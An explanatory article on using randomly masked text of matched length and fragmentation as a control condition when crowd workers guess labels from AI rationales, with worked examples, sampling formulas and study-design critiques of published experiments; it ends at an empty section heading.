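# Randomly masked text as a control condition in human tests of explanations

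## What the random-mask control is for

The random-mask control is a comparison condition in experiments on AI explanations that consist of a few words picked out of a longer text. In the usual experiment, people see only those words, with the rest of the text blanked out, and guess which category the full text belongs to. The control repeats the experiment with the same number of words picked at random. If people guess equally well from the random words, then any success they had with the explanation came from seeing some of the text, and choosing the words carefully didn't help them.

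### Rationales and the guessing test

Text classification sorts texts into predefined categories. One classifier assigns a film review the label "positive" or "negative", and another assigns a news item "world", "sports", "business" or "science". Neural networks do this well, but they compute the label using millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular review was labeled negative.

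A rationale is an attempt at an answer: the part of the input text that a model or method selects as the explanation of a prediction. There are two common ways to get one. Saliency methods start from a finished classifier. They give every word a score for its contribution to the output, and the highest-scoring words become the rationale. The other way is to build the selection into the model, a design that Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2016. Call the words of the text $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A first network, the selector, produces a mask $m_1, \dots, m_n$, in which each entry is 1 (keep the word) or 0 (hide it). A second network, the predictor, receives only the words with a 1 and computes the label from them. The share of words that stay visible is the length level,

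$$k = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n},$$

so a 200-word review with 20 visible words has a length level of 10%. Training rewards correct labels and penalises long selections, which drives the selector toward the fewest words that still suffice.

The guessing test measures whether words that suffice for the predictor also mean anything to a person. A judge, typically a paid crowd worker, sees the text with everything outside the rationale hidden and guesses the label. The judges' accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. "Right" could mean matching the model's output or matching the true category, and experimenters often avoid the choice by using only texts that the model classified correctly, where the two are the same. The reasoning behind the test is that if these words are the reason for the label, a person should be able to work out the label from them.

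### The trouble with length

People can learn something about a review from almost any few of its words, and they learn more from more words. If judges who see a rationale guess the label correctly 66% of the time, that looks like a modest success compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin between two labels, but some of the difference may come from seeing any words at all.

An invented review of twenty words makes the point concrete. Its label is negative: "The songs are lovely, but the plot drags, the jokes all fall flat and I left the cinema feeling bored." At a length level of 20%, four words stay visible. A sensible rationale might leave

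> … but … drags … flat … bored

and one random draw of four words leaves

> … songs … the … all … cinema …

A judge can infer with near certainty from the first line that the reviewer disliked the film, and "But" suggests that something kinder came before. The second line reveals only that the film has songs in it, so the judge has to guess whether the reviewer liked it.

That draw is only one of 4,845 possible ones, and many of the others reveal more. Three words in the review point to the correct verdict ("drags", "flat", "bored") and one points the wrong way ("lovely"). Over all possible draws, a judge who counts the visible words of each kind, goes with the majority and flips a coin when they tie is right 59% of the time with two random words, 66% with four, 81% with ten, and always with the full twenty. Accuracy rises even though the words are chosen at random, because a larger draw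 is more likely to include at least one of the three words that point to the correct verdict. That chance is 28% with two words, 51% with four and 89% with ten.

So a four-word rationale that brought this judge to 66% would have contributed nothing, because four randomly chosen words do as well. The rationale above brings the judge to 100%, which is 50 points better than guessing. Showing any four words accounts for 16 of those points, and the choice of words accounts for the other 34.

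Comparison with the full text has the opposite problem. Judges who see a tenth of a review will normally do worse than judges who see all of it, and the gap reflects both how much text was hidden and how well the remaining words were chosen. A poor score might mean that the selection was poor, or that no selection of that size could do better.

### The advantage over random

The remedy is to hold the amount of text fixed and vary only who, or what, picked the words. Write $A_{\text{rationale}}(k)$ for the judges' accuracy when they see the rationale at length level $k$, and $A_{\text{random}}(k)$ for their accuracy when they see randomly chosen words at the same length level. The advantage over random is

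$$A_{\text{rationale}}(k) - A_{\text{random}}(k).$$

It is one of two parts of the raw gain over chance:

$$A_{\text{rationale}}(k) - A_{\text{chance}} = \big[A_{\text{random}}(k) - A_{\text{chance}}\big] + \big[A_{\text{rationale}}(k) - A_{\text{random}}(k)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much the amount of text helps judges, and the second measures how much the selection of words helps them. The second can be negative, which means that judges would have done better with randomly chosen words.

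Real judges behave much like the invented one. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed crowd workers 100 film reviews and 100 news items with all but the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words masked. Seven saliency methods ranked the words by their importance to classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards. An eighth ranking gave every word a random score. Five workers judged each masked text, and it counted as recognised if the correct label got more votes than any other answer. The table compares the random words with those chosen by Integrated Gradients, the best of the seven methods. Integrated Gradients scores a word by adding up how sensitive the classifier's output is to it along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The figures are percentages of texts recognised, and the advantage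 is the difference in percentage points.

| Words shown | Reviews: random | Reviews: Integrated Gradients | Advantage | News: random | News: Integrated Gradients | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 74 | 49 | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| 10 | 42 | 81 | 39 | 57 | 81 | 24 |
| 20 | 41 | 87 | 46 | 70 | 87 | 17 |
| 30 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 77 | 79 | 2 |
| 40 | 54 | 87 | 33 | 73 | 80 | 7 |

As workers see more random words, recognition more than doubles on the reviews and rises from under half to around three quarters on the news. However, Lu and colleagues found many texts that workers recognised with fewer words and then misjudged with more, because a newly revealed word misled them. With random words, this happened for 42 of the 100 reviews.

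The news columns show most clearly why the raw score is a bad guide. Integrated Gradients scored 79% with both five words and thirty, but its advantage over random words fell from 33 points to 2. This is partly because news items in this collection are short. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of about 30 tokens (roughly, words), so at thirty words both versions leave a typical item almost intact. At a length level of 100%, the rationale and the random selection are the same text, so the advantage is zero by definition. The control is most useful at short lengths, where the two selections can differ more.

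Another row of the same data shows why chance is a weak baseline. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of a text, reached 33% on the news with five words. Blind guessing among the four categories would get 25%, and five random words reached 46%. An experimenter who compared LIME only with chance could correctly report that its words carry some information, but would miss that random words did better.

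The score expected by chance also depends on the answers workers are allowed to give. Workers in this experiment could answer "I don't know", which never counted as correct. That is why five random words from a film review scored 25% in a task with two labels, where forced guessing would give 50%. Input×Gradient, another of the seven methods, scored 46% with five words. An experimenter who compared that with 50% would conclude that the method was useless, although it scored 21 points more than random words. The random-mask control accounts for such effects because the judges in both conditions work under the same rules.

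### Three reference points

Interpreting a score from the guessing test therefore requires three other scores. The first is chance, which is what judges would score with no text. The second is their score with randomly chosen words at the same length level. The third is their score with the full text, which is roughly the best they could do and is usually below 100% because some reviews are mixed and some judges are careless. The advantage over random is the score for the selected words minus the score for random words. The full-text score minus the random-word score is about the largest advantage a selection could have. A five-point advantage means more if the full text would have added ten points over random words than if it would have added forty.

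Readers can do better with a good rationale than with the full text, because the rationale can leave out misleading passages. With Integrated Gradients, workers did worse on news items at thirty words than at twenty. Full-text performance is still worth measuring, but experimenters often skip it. Lu and colleagues ran no full-text condition, so their results have a lower reference point but no upper one.

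*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) sets the same requirement in a neighbouring field, which studies programs that predict which passages of a text readers will highlight. Readers highlight more near the beginning (the average highlight is 0.413 of the way through the text, compared with 0.500 for an even spread), so a program that marks only the opening already predicts well. The highlights also come from a limited and noisy sample of readers, so even a perfect program could not score 1.0. The paper concludes that a score means nothing without a floor and a ceiling measured under the same budget. The budget is the amount of text a program may mark, which is the same thing as the length level.

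### Plausible is not the same as faithful

All of this concerns what people can do with the visible words, not whether those words played any part in the model's decision. Researchers distinguish the two using the terms faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how much sense it makes to people as a reason for the label.

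A rationale's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it helps people find the right label. In the earlier example, the classifier might have called the review of the film with songs negative because most musicals in its training data had bad reviews. The faithful rationale would then be "songs", but judges who saw only that word could not tell which label was right. "Drags", "flat" and "bored" would lead them to the right label while misrepresenting how the classifier reached it.

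This happens with real classifiers. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowd workers to guess a classifier's output from texts with the most influential words highlighted. One text was a negative film review that the classifier had labelled positive. The explanation method, which removes words one at a time and measures how the output changes, had picked out words including "quentin" and "clint", names the classifier had learned to associate with praise because of the make-up of its training data. These words probably did influence the classifier, but they made no sense as reasons for a positive label, and most of the workers guessed wrong.

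The opposite failure is easier to produce and harder to notice. A program could ignore the classifier, look up the text's words in a dictionary of positive and negative words, and display the strongest ones. Judges would guess well from these words, and much better than from randomly chosen ones, even though the selection would explain nothing about the classifier.

The guessing test, with or without its control, thus provides evidence about plausibility and usefulness to readers. Jain and colleagues count a person's ability to predict the label from the rationale as one component of plausibility. For faithfulness, they rely on how the model is built. Its predictor receives only the selected words, so it cannot have used any others, regardless of how people judge the selection. This guarantee is limited, because it doesn't explain why the selector chose those words or how the predictor combined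 them.

A short extract that lets people sort documents accurately by hand saves them time, whether or not it reflects how a model works. An extract that helps them no more than random words of the same length isn't useful in this way. The random-mask control can therefore settle whether an extract is useful to readers, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

### Where the control came from

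Random words were first included in these experiments as one more method to compare. In Nguyen's 2018 study, workers guessed the classifier's output correctly 52% of the time on film reviews with randomly chosen highlights, against 80% to 87% with the explanation methods. On newsgroup messages, the figures were 62% and 74% to 79%. Those workers could read the whole text, so the random condition controlled for the highlighting and not for the amount of visible text. Rationale studies then adopted random controls. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) hid the rest of the text and included both random words and random short phrases. Jain and colleagues added random rationales of matched length in 2020. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) matched random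 words to rationales at five length levels. When judges saw 10% of a film review, they were right 61% of the time with the rationale and 63% with the random words.

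## Building the random mask

The score for random words depends on how the experimenter picks and displays them. In one study, judges scored 19 points higher with a random passage than with the same number of scattered random words. Building the control takes six steps: choose the unit of selection, match the number of visible units, match the number of fragments (unbroken runs of visible words), draw a mask, hide the rest of the text, and decide how many masks each text needs. From here on, $n$ is the number of words in the text, $k$ the number of visible words and $m$ the number of fragments. The length level, which the earlier formulas called $k$, is now $k/n$.

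### Words, tokens or sentences

Language models process text as subword tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer word such as "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". Explanation methods built on these models score tokens, but judges read words, so experimenters first convert the token scores to word scores. Shen and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its tokens. Jain and colleagues, when they used the model's attention weights as scores, gave each word the sum of its tokens' scores.

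The control should count words after tokens are converted to whole words. Suppose a rationale consists of the three tokens of "unwatchable" and the control draws three tokens at random. Those three will usually belong to different words, so if the display completes each word, the control shows three words and the rationale shows one. Many review datasets also store commas and full stops as separate tokens, so some of the tokens drawn at random will be punctuation. Attaching each mark to the preceding word solves this.

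If a method selects whole sentences, the control should too, because people understand a sentence more easily than the same number of loose words. But sentences vary in length, so two selections of three sentences can differ substantially in word count. One fix is to redraw the random sentences until their total word count is close to the rationale's, say within 5%.

### How many words to show

The control needs the same $k$ as the rationale in each text. $k$ should be the number of words judges saw, which can differ from the number the experimenter requested. Jain and colleagues found that two earlier rationale models tended to select either the entire text or nothing, and had to cut the output to the intended length.

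Matching the amount of selected text on average is a weaker control than matching it in each review. For film reviews, Jain and colleagues set the model rationales and the random selections to 30% of the text because human annotators had marked 31% on average. But the annotators marked as much as 91% of one test review. The human and random selections in their study therefore contain about the same amount of text across the dataset, but can differ widely in length within a single review.

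The length can be a share of the text or a fixed number of words. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), which asked people to guess which aspect of a beer a passage was about, used 10, 20 or 30 words whatever the length of the review. Either rule works if the explanation and the control both follow it. Rounding can change the share noticeably in short texts. For example, 10% of a 17-word sentence is 1.7 words, and showing two raises the share to 12%.

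Text length can also skew results in studies without human readers. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) studied how worked examples in a prompt change a language model's internal state. Longer prompts change it more regardless of content, so the study measured the change caused by random text of equal length. After this correction, larger changes were associated with better performance on a topic-classification test (rank correlation 0.65). Under the hypothesis that examples distort the model's processing, the correlation would have been negative.

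### How many fragments

A reader learns more from twenty visible words that form a sentence than from twenty isolated words. Shen and colleagues give the example of a review in which "life-affirming" follows a "not", so anyone who sees only the adjective will take it for praise.

Many rationale models favour long fragments by design. Write the mask's entries as $z_i$ (1 for visible, 0 for hidden), because $m$ now counts fragments. The training objectives that Jain and colleagues and Shen and colleagues describe include a penalty proportional to

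$$\sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}|,$$

which counts the switches between hidden and visible text. A fragment in the middle of a text adds two switches, so the penalty pushes the model towards fewer fragments. Nothing pushes random words together. If an experimenter picks $k$ words without any constraint, they form $k(n-k+1)/n$ fragments on average. For 73 words from a 728-word review, that is about 66 fragments, nearly all of them single words. A rationale made of phrases could beat such a control merely by being readable.

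The human study by Jain and colleagues suggests how much this matters. It used 100 test texts from a dataset of film reviews and 100 from MultiRC, which pairs a passage with a question and a proposed answer that the judge marks as correct or incorrect. Three crowd workers judged each masked text, and the majority label counted as the response. The selections were made at random, by the 2016 method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, and by FRESH, the method Jain and colleagues proposed, which takes its word scores from a separate classifier. Each method supplied both scattered words and a single span, at a length level of 30% for reviews and 20% for MultiRC. The table gives the percentage of texts that judges labelled correctly.

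| Selection | Reviews: scattered | Reviews: one span | MultiRC: scattered | MultiRC: one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65 | 84 | 58 | 65 |
| Lei and colleagues | 84 | 88 | 66 | 57 |
| FRESH | 87 | 92 | 65 | 69 |

With the human-marked rationales, judges reached 99% on the reviews and 87% on MultiRC.

On the reviews, joining the random words into one span raised the control from 65% to 84%. This 19-point gain is more than twice FRESH's 8-point lead over a random span. If Jain and colleagues had compared FRESH's span with scattered random words, they would have found a 27-point lead, mostly due to the form of the mask. With 100 texts per condition, the 19-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8-point lead could be.

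Among scattered selections, FRESH led by 22 points, but a fair comparison needs equal fragmentation, and this one probably lacked it.

Judges rated FRESH's scattered words 3.63 out of 5 for readability and scattered random words 2.07. This suggests that many of FRESH's highest-scoring words were next to each other, so part of the 22 points may reflect longer fragments.

The MultiRC results are less regular. The single span chosen by the method of Lei and colleagues scored 57%, below the 65% for a random span. A judge who always gave the more common answer would also score about 57%, since the two answers split roughly 57 to 43 in the test set. When the same method chose scattered words, it beat scattered random words by 8 points. An experimenter who ran only one form of the control could have found the method better or worse than random, depending on the form, although differences of this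 size could be due to chance.

### Drawing the mask

Once $n$, $k$ and $m$ are fixed, the fairest draw gives every mask with those numbers the same probability. The number of such masks is

$$\binom{k-1}{m-1}\binom{n-k+1}{m},$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things out of $a$. Balado and Silvestre (2026) derive this formula in *Systematic Enumeration of Fundamental Quantities Involving Runs in Binary Strings* and credit earlier versions to Stevens, Mood and others. Its two factors correspond to two independent choices, which also provide a way of drawing a mask:

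1. Line up the $k$ visible words. There are $k-1$ gaps between them. Pick $m-1$ gaps at random and cut there, which gives the lengths of the $m$ fragments.
2. Line up the $n-k$ hidden words. There are $n-k+1$ places where a fragment could go: before the first hidden word, between any two neighbours, or after the last. Pick $m$ different places at random.
3. Put the fragments into those places in order. The resulting pattern determines which words of the real text stay visible.

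Take a text of ten words, with four visible in two fragments. There are three ways to cut four words into two fragments (1+3, 2+2 and 3+1) and $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ ways to place them among the six hidden words, so there are 63 masks. Suppose the draw produces lengths of 1 and 3, and picks the third and sixth of the seven places. The single word then follows two hidden words, and the group of three follows five:

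> ○ ○ ● ○ ○ ○ ● ● ● ○

The third, seventh, eighth and ninth words are visible. Every mask arises from exactly one combination of cuts and places, so all 63 are equally likely. Two fragments can't merge, because their places differ and at least one hidden word always separates them.

Without a limit on fragments there are $\binom{10}{4} = 210$ masks: 7 with one fragment, 63 with two, 105 with three and 35 with four. A random draw from these would have two fragments, like the rationale, only 30% of the time. With ten words, one could redraw until the number is right. With 73 visible words out of 728 and a rationale of five fragments, a draw would practically never have the right number, so the three-step procedure is necessary.

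Ready-made functions need checking before they serve as a control. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, documents one that generates random spans for training language models. It fixes the number of selected tokens and spans, and all the masks it can produce are equally likely. But every mask starts with an unselected run and has as many selected runs as unselected ones, so it always ends with a selected run. In the ten-word example, the function could produce only 15 of the 63 masks. If the selected words are the visible ones, judges would always see the last word and never the first. This could make the control too strong, because reviewers often put their verdict at the end, as in the sample review that Shen and colleagues used to instruct their judges.

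### The generator of Shen and colleagues

Shen and colleagues matched the number of words at each length level, but they matched the number of fragments only on average. They calculated the mean number of fragments in their model's rationales across the whole film-review dataset, then picked that many random spans with the right total length.

Giving every control the average number of fragments is much better than scattering the words, but it leaves a mismatch in individual reviews. If one review's rationale has four fragments, another's has sixteen, and the average is ten, the first control will be more broken up than its rationale and the second less. Review length makes this worse because, at a fixed length level, a long review has more visible words and usually more fragments, so the average tends to be too low for long reviews and too high for short ones. In a short review, the average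 may even be impossible to reach. At 10%, a 60-word review has six visible words, which cannot form ten fragments.

These errors would cancel out only if each additional fragment reduced accuracy by the same amount, and there is no reason to expect that. Their net effect is probably small compared with the 19-point gap between the two extreme forms in the study by Jain and colleagues. But random words scored only two points higher than the rationale at the 10% level, so even a small effect could change which scored higher. Counting the fragments in each rationale and passing that number to the sampler removes the problem and takes almost no extra work.

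### Hiding the other words

How the hidden words are displayed can also reveal information. If every hidden word leaves one blank, judges can see how long the review is and where each fragment appears in it. A judge who knows that reviews tend to end with a verdict will give more weight to the last fragment. Shen and colleagues replaced the hidden text with ellipses of random length so that judges could not infer the length of the review. *Invariant Rationalization* blocked out the unselected words instead.

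The experimenter has to display the rationale and the control in the same way. The display can still favour one of them, because showing where the fragments sit in the text helps whichever selection includes more informative positions. Random-length ellipses remove most of this positional information. Placing one at the start and one at the end of every text also prevents judges from recognising a fragment as the opening or closing words. Judges can still count the fragments, which is another reason to match $m$.

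### How many masks for each text

A single random mask can help or mislead the judge by chance. In the invented twenty-word film review from earlier, four random words lead the word-counting judge to the right answer for 43% of the possible masks and to the wrong one for 12%. For the remaining 45%, the judge flips a coin. In an experiment with 100 texts that all behaved like this one, using one mask per text would give the average accuracy a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 3.3 points from the choice of masks alone. Using ten masks per text would reduce that to 1.1 points.

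Extra draws take little effort when a computer does the judging. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), which tested whether counts of psychologically meaningful words help software detect depression, averaged its random controls over 30 independent draws for each split of the data. Human judges, however, must be paid for every answer. One mask per text is acceptable if there are many texts and only the average matters, because the luck of individual draws then largely evens out, but it is not enough to establish whether the rationale beat random words in one particular review.

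If the analysis counts individual answers, giving each judge a fresh mask uses a fixed budget more efficiently than having several judges read the same one. With majority votes, however, three judges who see different random masks of the same review can together draw on up to three times as much text as any one of them saw. Three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority 72% of the time, but judges who all read the same rationale tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less. An experimenter who uses majority votes should therefore show all the voters the same mask and hold a separate vote for each additional mask.

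### Why random words can score well

As in the invented review, random words help when they include one that reveals the label. Call such words cues, and suppose a text contains $c$ of them. The chance that $k$ randomly scattered words include at least one cue is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of masks that miss every cue. The average film review in the data of Jain and colleagues has 728 tokens. If 20 of them were cues, a random draw of 73 tokens, or 10%, would include at least one cue with a probability of 0.88, and about two on average. In another of their datasets, where sentences average 17 tokens, the probability is only 0.23 with two cues and two visible words. These values of $c$ are invented, but they show why random words are a much tougher comparison in long texts than in short ones when a similar share of the words is visible.

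Finding a cue doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A judge who was always right after seeing a cue and otherwise flipped a coin would score 94% on the long review. Shen and colleagues' judges scored 63% when shown a random 10% of the words, about what this model predicts for a review with only three cues. Real reviews contain many more opinionated words, but these often conflict or mislead. Shen and colleagues warned judges in their instructions that phrases such as "love interest" may describe the plot rather than the reviewer's opinion.

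Evidence about the label is also spread more widely through a text than a short rationale suggests. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts with human-marked rationales, explains that the marked passages are generally sufficient for a judgement but don't necessarily include all the evidence. For some datasets, its creators also collected more complete markings. In the film reviews that Jain and colleagues used, the marked passages cover 9% of the average training review and 31% of the average test review, probably because the test annotators tried to mark everything relevant. If nearly a third of a review is relevant to the verdict, a random span covering 30% of the review, about 218 words on average, has a good chance of including some of that evidence, which makes the 84% less surprising.

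### Stricter matches

A rationale can still beat a random mask with the same $k$ and $m$ for fairly simple reasons, such as that it excludes words like "the". An experimenter can rule out some of these reasons by restricting the random draw further.

Matching position means drawing each random fragment from the same part of the text, for example the same tenth, as the corresponding fragment of the rationale. The rationale then can't do better just because it comes from an informative region, such as the end of a review, so any remaining advantage comes from the choice of words within that region.

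Matching part of speech means replacing adjectives with random adjectives from the same text, verbs with verbs, and so on. In the invented review, the rationale was "but", "drags", "flat" and "bored". The review has two conjunctions, five verbs and three adjectives ("lovely", "flat" and "bored"). If the control draws one conjunction, one verb and two adjectives, the word-counting judge is right 73% of the time, compared with 66% when the control draws any four words. The rationale's advantage falls from 34 points to 27, so choosing informative kinds of words accounted for 7 of the original 34 points.

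Matching word frequency means drawing words that are about as common in general use as those in the rationale. The rationale then gets no credit just for favoring rare words, which tend to be more specific. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* applied a similar principle to numbers. Its random control drew values from each feature's real distribution but broke their link to individual participants.

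Matching the control more strictly to the rationale can make the test worse. Recognising that adjectives matter in reviews may be part of what a good method should do, and a control matched on part of speech hides that ability. Each restriction also leaves fewer masks to draw from. If a text has only one adjective and the rationale includes it, the matched control must show it too, which makes the two conditions more alike for a reason unrelated to the method's quality. Some overlap is normal even without restrictions, since each word of the rationale has a probability of $k/n$ of appearing in a random selection of scattered words. Excluding the rationale's words from the draw would be a mistake, because the control would then contain only words the method did not select, which are easier to beat than a random selection.

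## Running the study with human judges

After generating the random masks, the experimenter has to choose the texts, decide which answer counts as correct, assign masked texts to judges, word the question and decide what to record. The 2022 study by Shen and colleagues is a useful example because it documents most of these choices, some of which affect how much we can trust its result at 10%.

### The texts and the rationale model

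To test how a rationale's length affects its usefulness to people, Shen and colleagues needed rationales of several lengths for the same review. They built LimitedInk, a rationale model based on BERT that keeps whatever share of the words the experimenter sets. They trained five versions, which keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words. Each version learned separately which words to keep, so a review's 10% rationale isn't necessarily part of its 20% rationale.

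The 50% version classified film reviews almost as well as a BERT classifier that read the full text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for BERT. Shen and colleagues published no classification scores on film reviews for the other four versions. If the 10% version was a weak classifier, that may be why its rationales didn't help judges, rather than their short length.

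Shen and colleagues also compared the rationales with passages that human annotators had marked. The 50% rationales contained half of the marked words, more than earlier models had selected. But a random half of each review would also contain half of the marked words on average, so this figure is not evidence that the rationales were better than a random selection. Comparisons with human annotations need a length-matched control as much as the guessing test does.

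The human study used 100 reviews drawn at random from the test-set reviews that the model had classified correctly. Each review appeared in ten versions, with one rationale and one random mask at each of the five length levels, for a total of 1,000 masked texts.

### Which label counts as correct

Scoring judges' answers against the true label measures how well the visible words help people judge the review. To test whether the words help people predict the model, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation, the answers should be scored against the model's label.

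Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a judge's score is the same whether it is measured against the model's labels or the true ones. They describe the result as accuracy in predicting the model's labels, but they asked judges whether the review was positive or negative, and never mentioned a model in the instructions. A judge who understood film reviews perfectly and knew nothing about LimitedInk would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't distinguish predicting the model from judging the review.

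A random sample of texts would only partly solve this. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the same perfect judge would still match its output on 90% of the texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the shortcut by balancing their test items. Within each category, the model had classified half the items correctly and half incorrectly, so anyone who always named the true label would match the model half the time. They also told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

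The guessing test by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni shows how much the choice can matter. Judges saw up to three words or short phrases from a text and guessed its category. A guess counted as correct if it matched the model's label, though the model had misclassified half of the 100 texts. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with larger rewards and penalties for confident answers. The table gives results on Amazon product reviews for LIME, which selected single words, and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the model's output back through its layers and here selected phrases. Each method appears with its matching control, either random words or random phrases.

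| Selection | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 |

On correctly classified reviews, both methods beat their random controls. On misclassified reviews, LIME kept nearly all of its lead, but LRP lost its lead entirely. An experimenter who used only correctly classified reviews would have missed that LRP's phrases helped people predict the model only when the model was right.

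LIME's score of 0.64 is a success only if the aim is to predict the model's output. The words LIME selected led people to the model's wrong answer, so anyone using them to sort reviews would have repeated the model's mistakes. The experimenter should choose the target label based on what the explanation is for, and should report results separately for correctly classified and misclassified texts.

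Using only correctly classified texts also slightly favours the rationales over the random masks. LimitedInk's predictor receives only the selected words, so a correct classification means that those words were enough for the predictor, while the random masks were not checked in this way. Shen and colleagues don't specify whether all five versions had to classify a review correctly or only one, so the size of this effect is unclear. It can't explain why the shortest rationales did badly, though, because it works in their favour.

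### Who sees which version

A judge who saw several versions of one review would gradually read most of it. Shen and colleagues prevented this by dividing the 100 reviews into 20 batches of five and the judges into ten groups. In each batch, every group saw all five reviews once, each at a different length level. Groups 1 to 5 saw rationales, and groups 6 to 10 saw random words in the same pattern:

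| Rationale group | Random group | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 7 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 9 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Every length level appears once in each row and once in each column, an arrangement called a Latin square. If all the judges finish, each review and each group therefore contributes equally to every length level.

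The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Shen and colleagues qualified 200 workers and assigned 20 at random to each group. Each task was one row of the table for one batch, and they wanted seven workers from the relevant group to complete each of the 200 tasks. Restricting every task to a single group made recruitment slow. After six days, 110 of the 200 workers had taken part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments. They made 5,845 guesses, which is nearly six for each masked text and about 53 per worker on average.

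The rotation's one weakness is that different people judged the rationales and the random words. If the rationale groups happened to contain more careless readers, the rationales would look worse than they were. Comparisons between lengths, such as 10% and 50% rationales, don't have this problem because every judge saw all five length levels.

Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but the reported gap at 10% was only two points. If the judges' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each condition had 55 equally active judges, the choice of judges alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of 1.9 points.

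Experimenters can avoid this by swapping the two columns of group numbers in every second batch. Group 1 would then see rationales in ten batches and random words in the other ten. Nobody would see a review twice, the number of guesses would stay the same, and each judge who worked on both kinds of batch would allow a comparison between the conditions. Shuffling the five texts within each task would also help. If judges saw them in the order of the table, a 30% text almost always followed a 20% text, and any effect of one text on the next would influence some length levels more than others.

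### The question and the possible answers

The task page gave judges two slightly different instructions. The question asked whether "the movie review" was positive or negative, while a line above it asked for the sentiment of "the displayed parts". These usually have the same answer, but they differ in the cases that matter most, such as when a negative review contains a sentence of praise and the mask reveals only that sentence. A judge who correctly called the displayed part positive would then get the review's sentiment wrong. A clearer page would ask only about the full review and warn that the visible words might be unrepresentative.

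Judges could answer "Positive", "Negative" or "It's an Empty Input". A note explained that empty reviews usually came from data processing errors. The third option is a reasonable way to report a technical fault, but a judge who saw only a few uninformative words could also use it to avoid guessing. Judges seem to have chosen it more often for the shortest rationales than for equally short random selections. It also lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing from a half to a third.

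Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave judges a "no preference" option, which scored zero, halfway between a right and a wrong answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every item because earlier tests had let participants skip items. Skipping favours explanations that are clear in a few cases and useless in the rest, since hard texts that leave judges unsure don't lower the method's score.

In a test with a random-mask control, a forced choice between the two labels is better than letting judges skip. Chance accuracy is then exactly 50%, and differences in how readily judges give up don't affect the results. Judges can report display faults with a separate button, so that the experimenter can check whether the text was really missing and collect a replacement answer.

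### What to record besides accuracy

Shen and colleagues also asked judges to rate their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (very confident). At the 10% level, judges were no more confident with the rationales than with random words. But the descriptions of the five ratings referred to the visible text as much as to the judge's confidence. A rating of 5, for instance, meant that the text showed a clear attitude and reflected the sentiment of the full review. So judges might have rated how opinionated the words were rather than their own confidence.

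Judges' confidence is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of error that look the same in an accuracy score. Judges who answer wrongly but know they are guessing got too little information from the words, while judges who are confident in a wrong answer were misled by them. The second error is worse for anyone who relies on such extracts at work.

Combining confidence and accuracy into one score hides whether judges were unsure or wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni awarded 1 point for a confident correct answer and 0.5 for an unconfident one, and deducted the same amounts for wrong answers. A method scores 0.5 if every judge is right but unsure, and also if every judge is sure but a quarter of them are wrong. Separate scores for accuracy and confidence would distinguish these two results.

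Ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for a guessing test. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's output, and compared the ratings with how accurately the same people predicted the model's outputs. They found no evidence that the two were related. For film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy associated with a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points, so a weak relationship remains possible.

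Judges' response times are easy to record, but Shen and colleagues reported none. A rationale that brings judges to the same accuracy as random words but in half the time would still be useful. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and language models, used a convenient procedure in which participants read a prompt and then pressed the space bar to reveal two possible answers. The time before the key press was recorded as reading time, and the time after it as choosing time. In a guessing test, reading time would show whether a selection is hard to read, and choosing time would show whether it leaves the judge undecided.

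Response times also help identify people who aren't reading. That study excluded 20 participants who averaged less than a second per response or failed more than one of five attention checks. The experimenter should fix such rules before seeing the results and apply them equally to both conditions. Excluding people for fast answers needs particular care, because a good short rationale may let a judge answer quickly.

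### Finding judges who read the text

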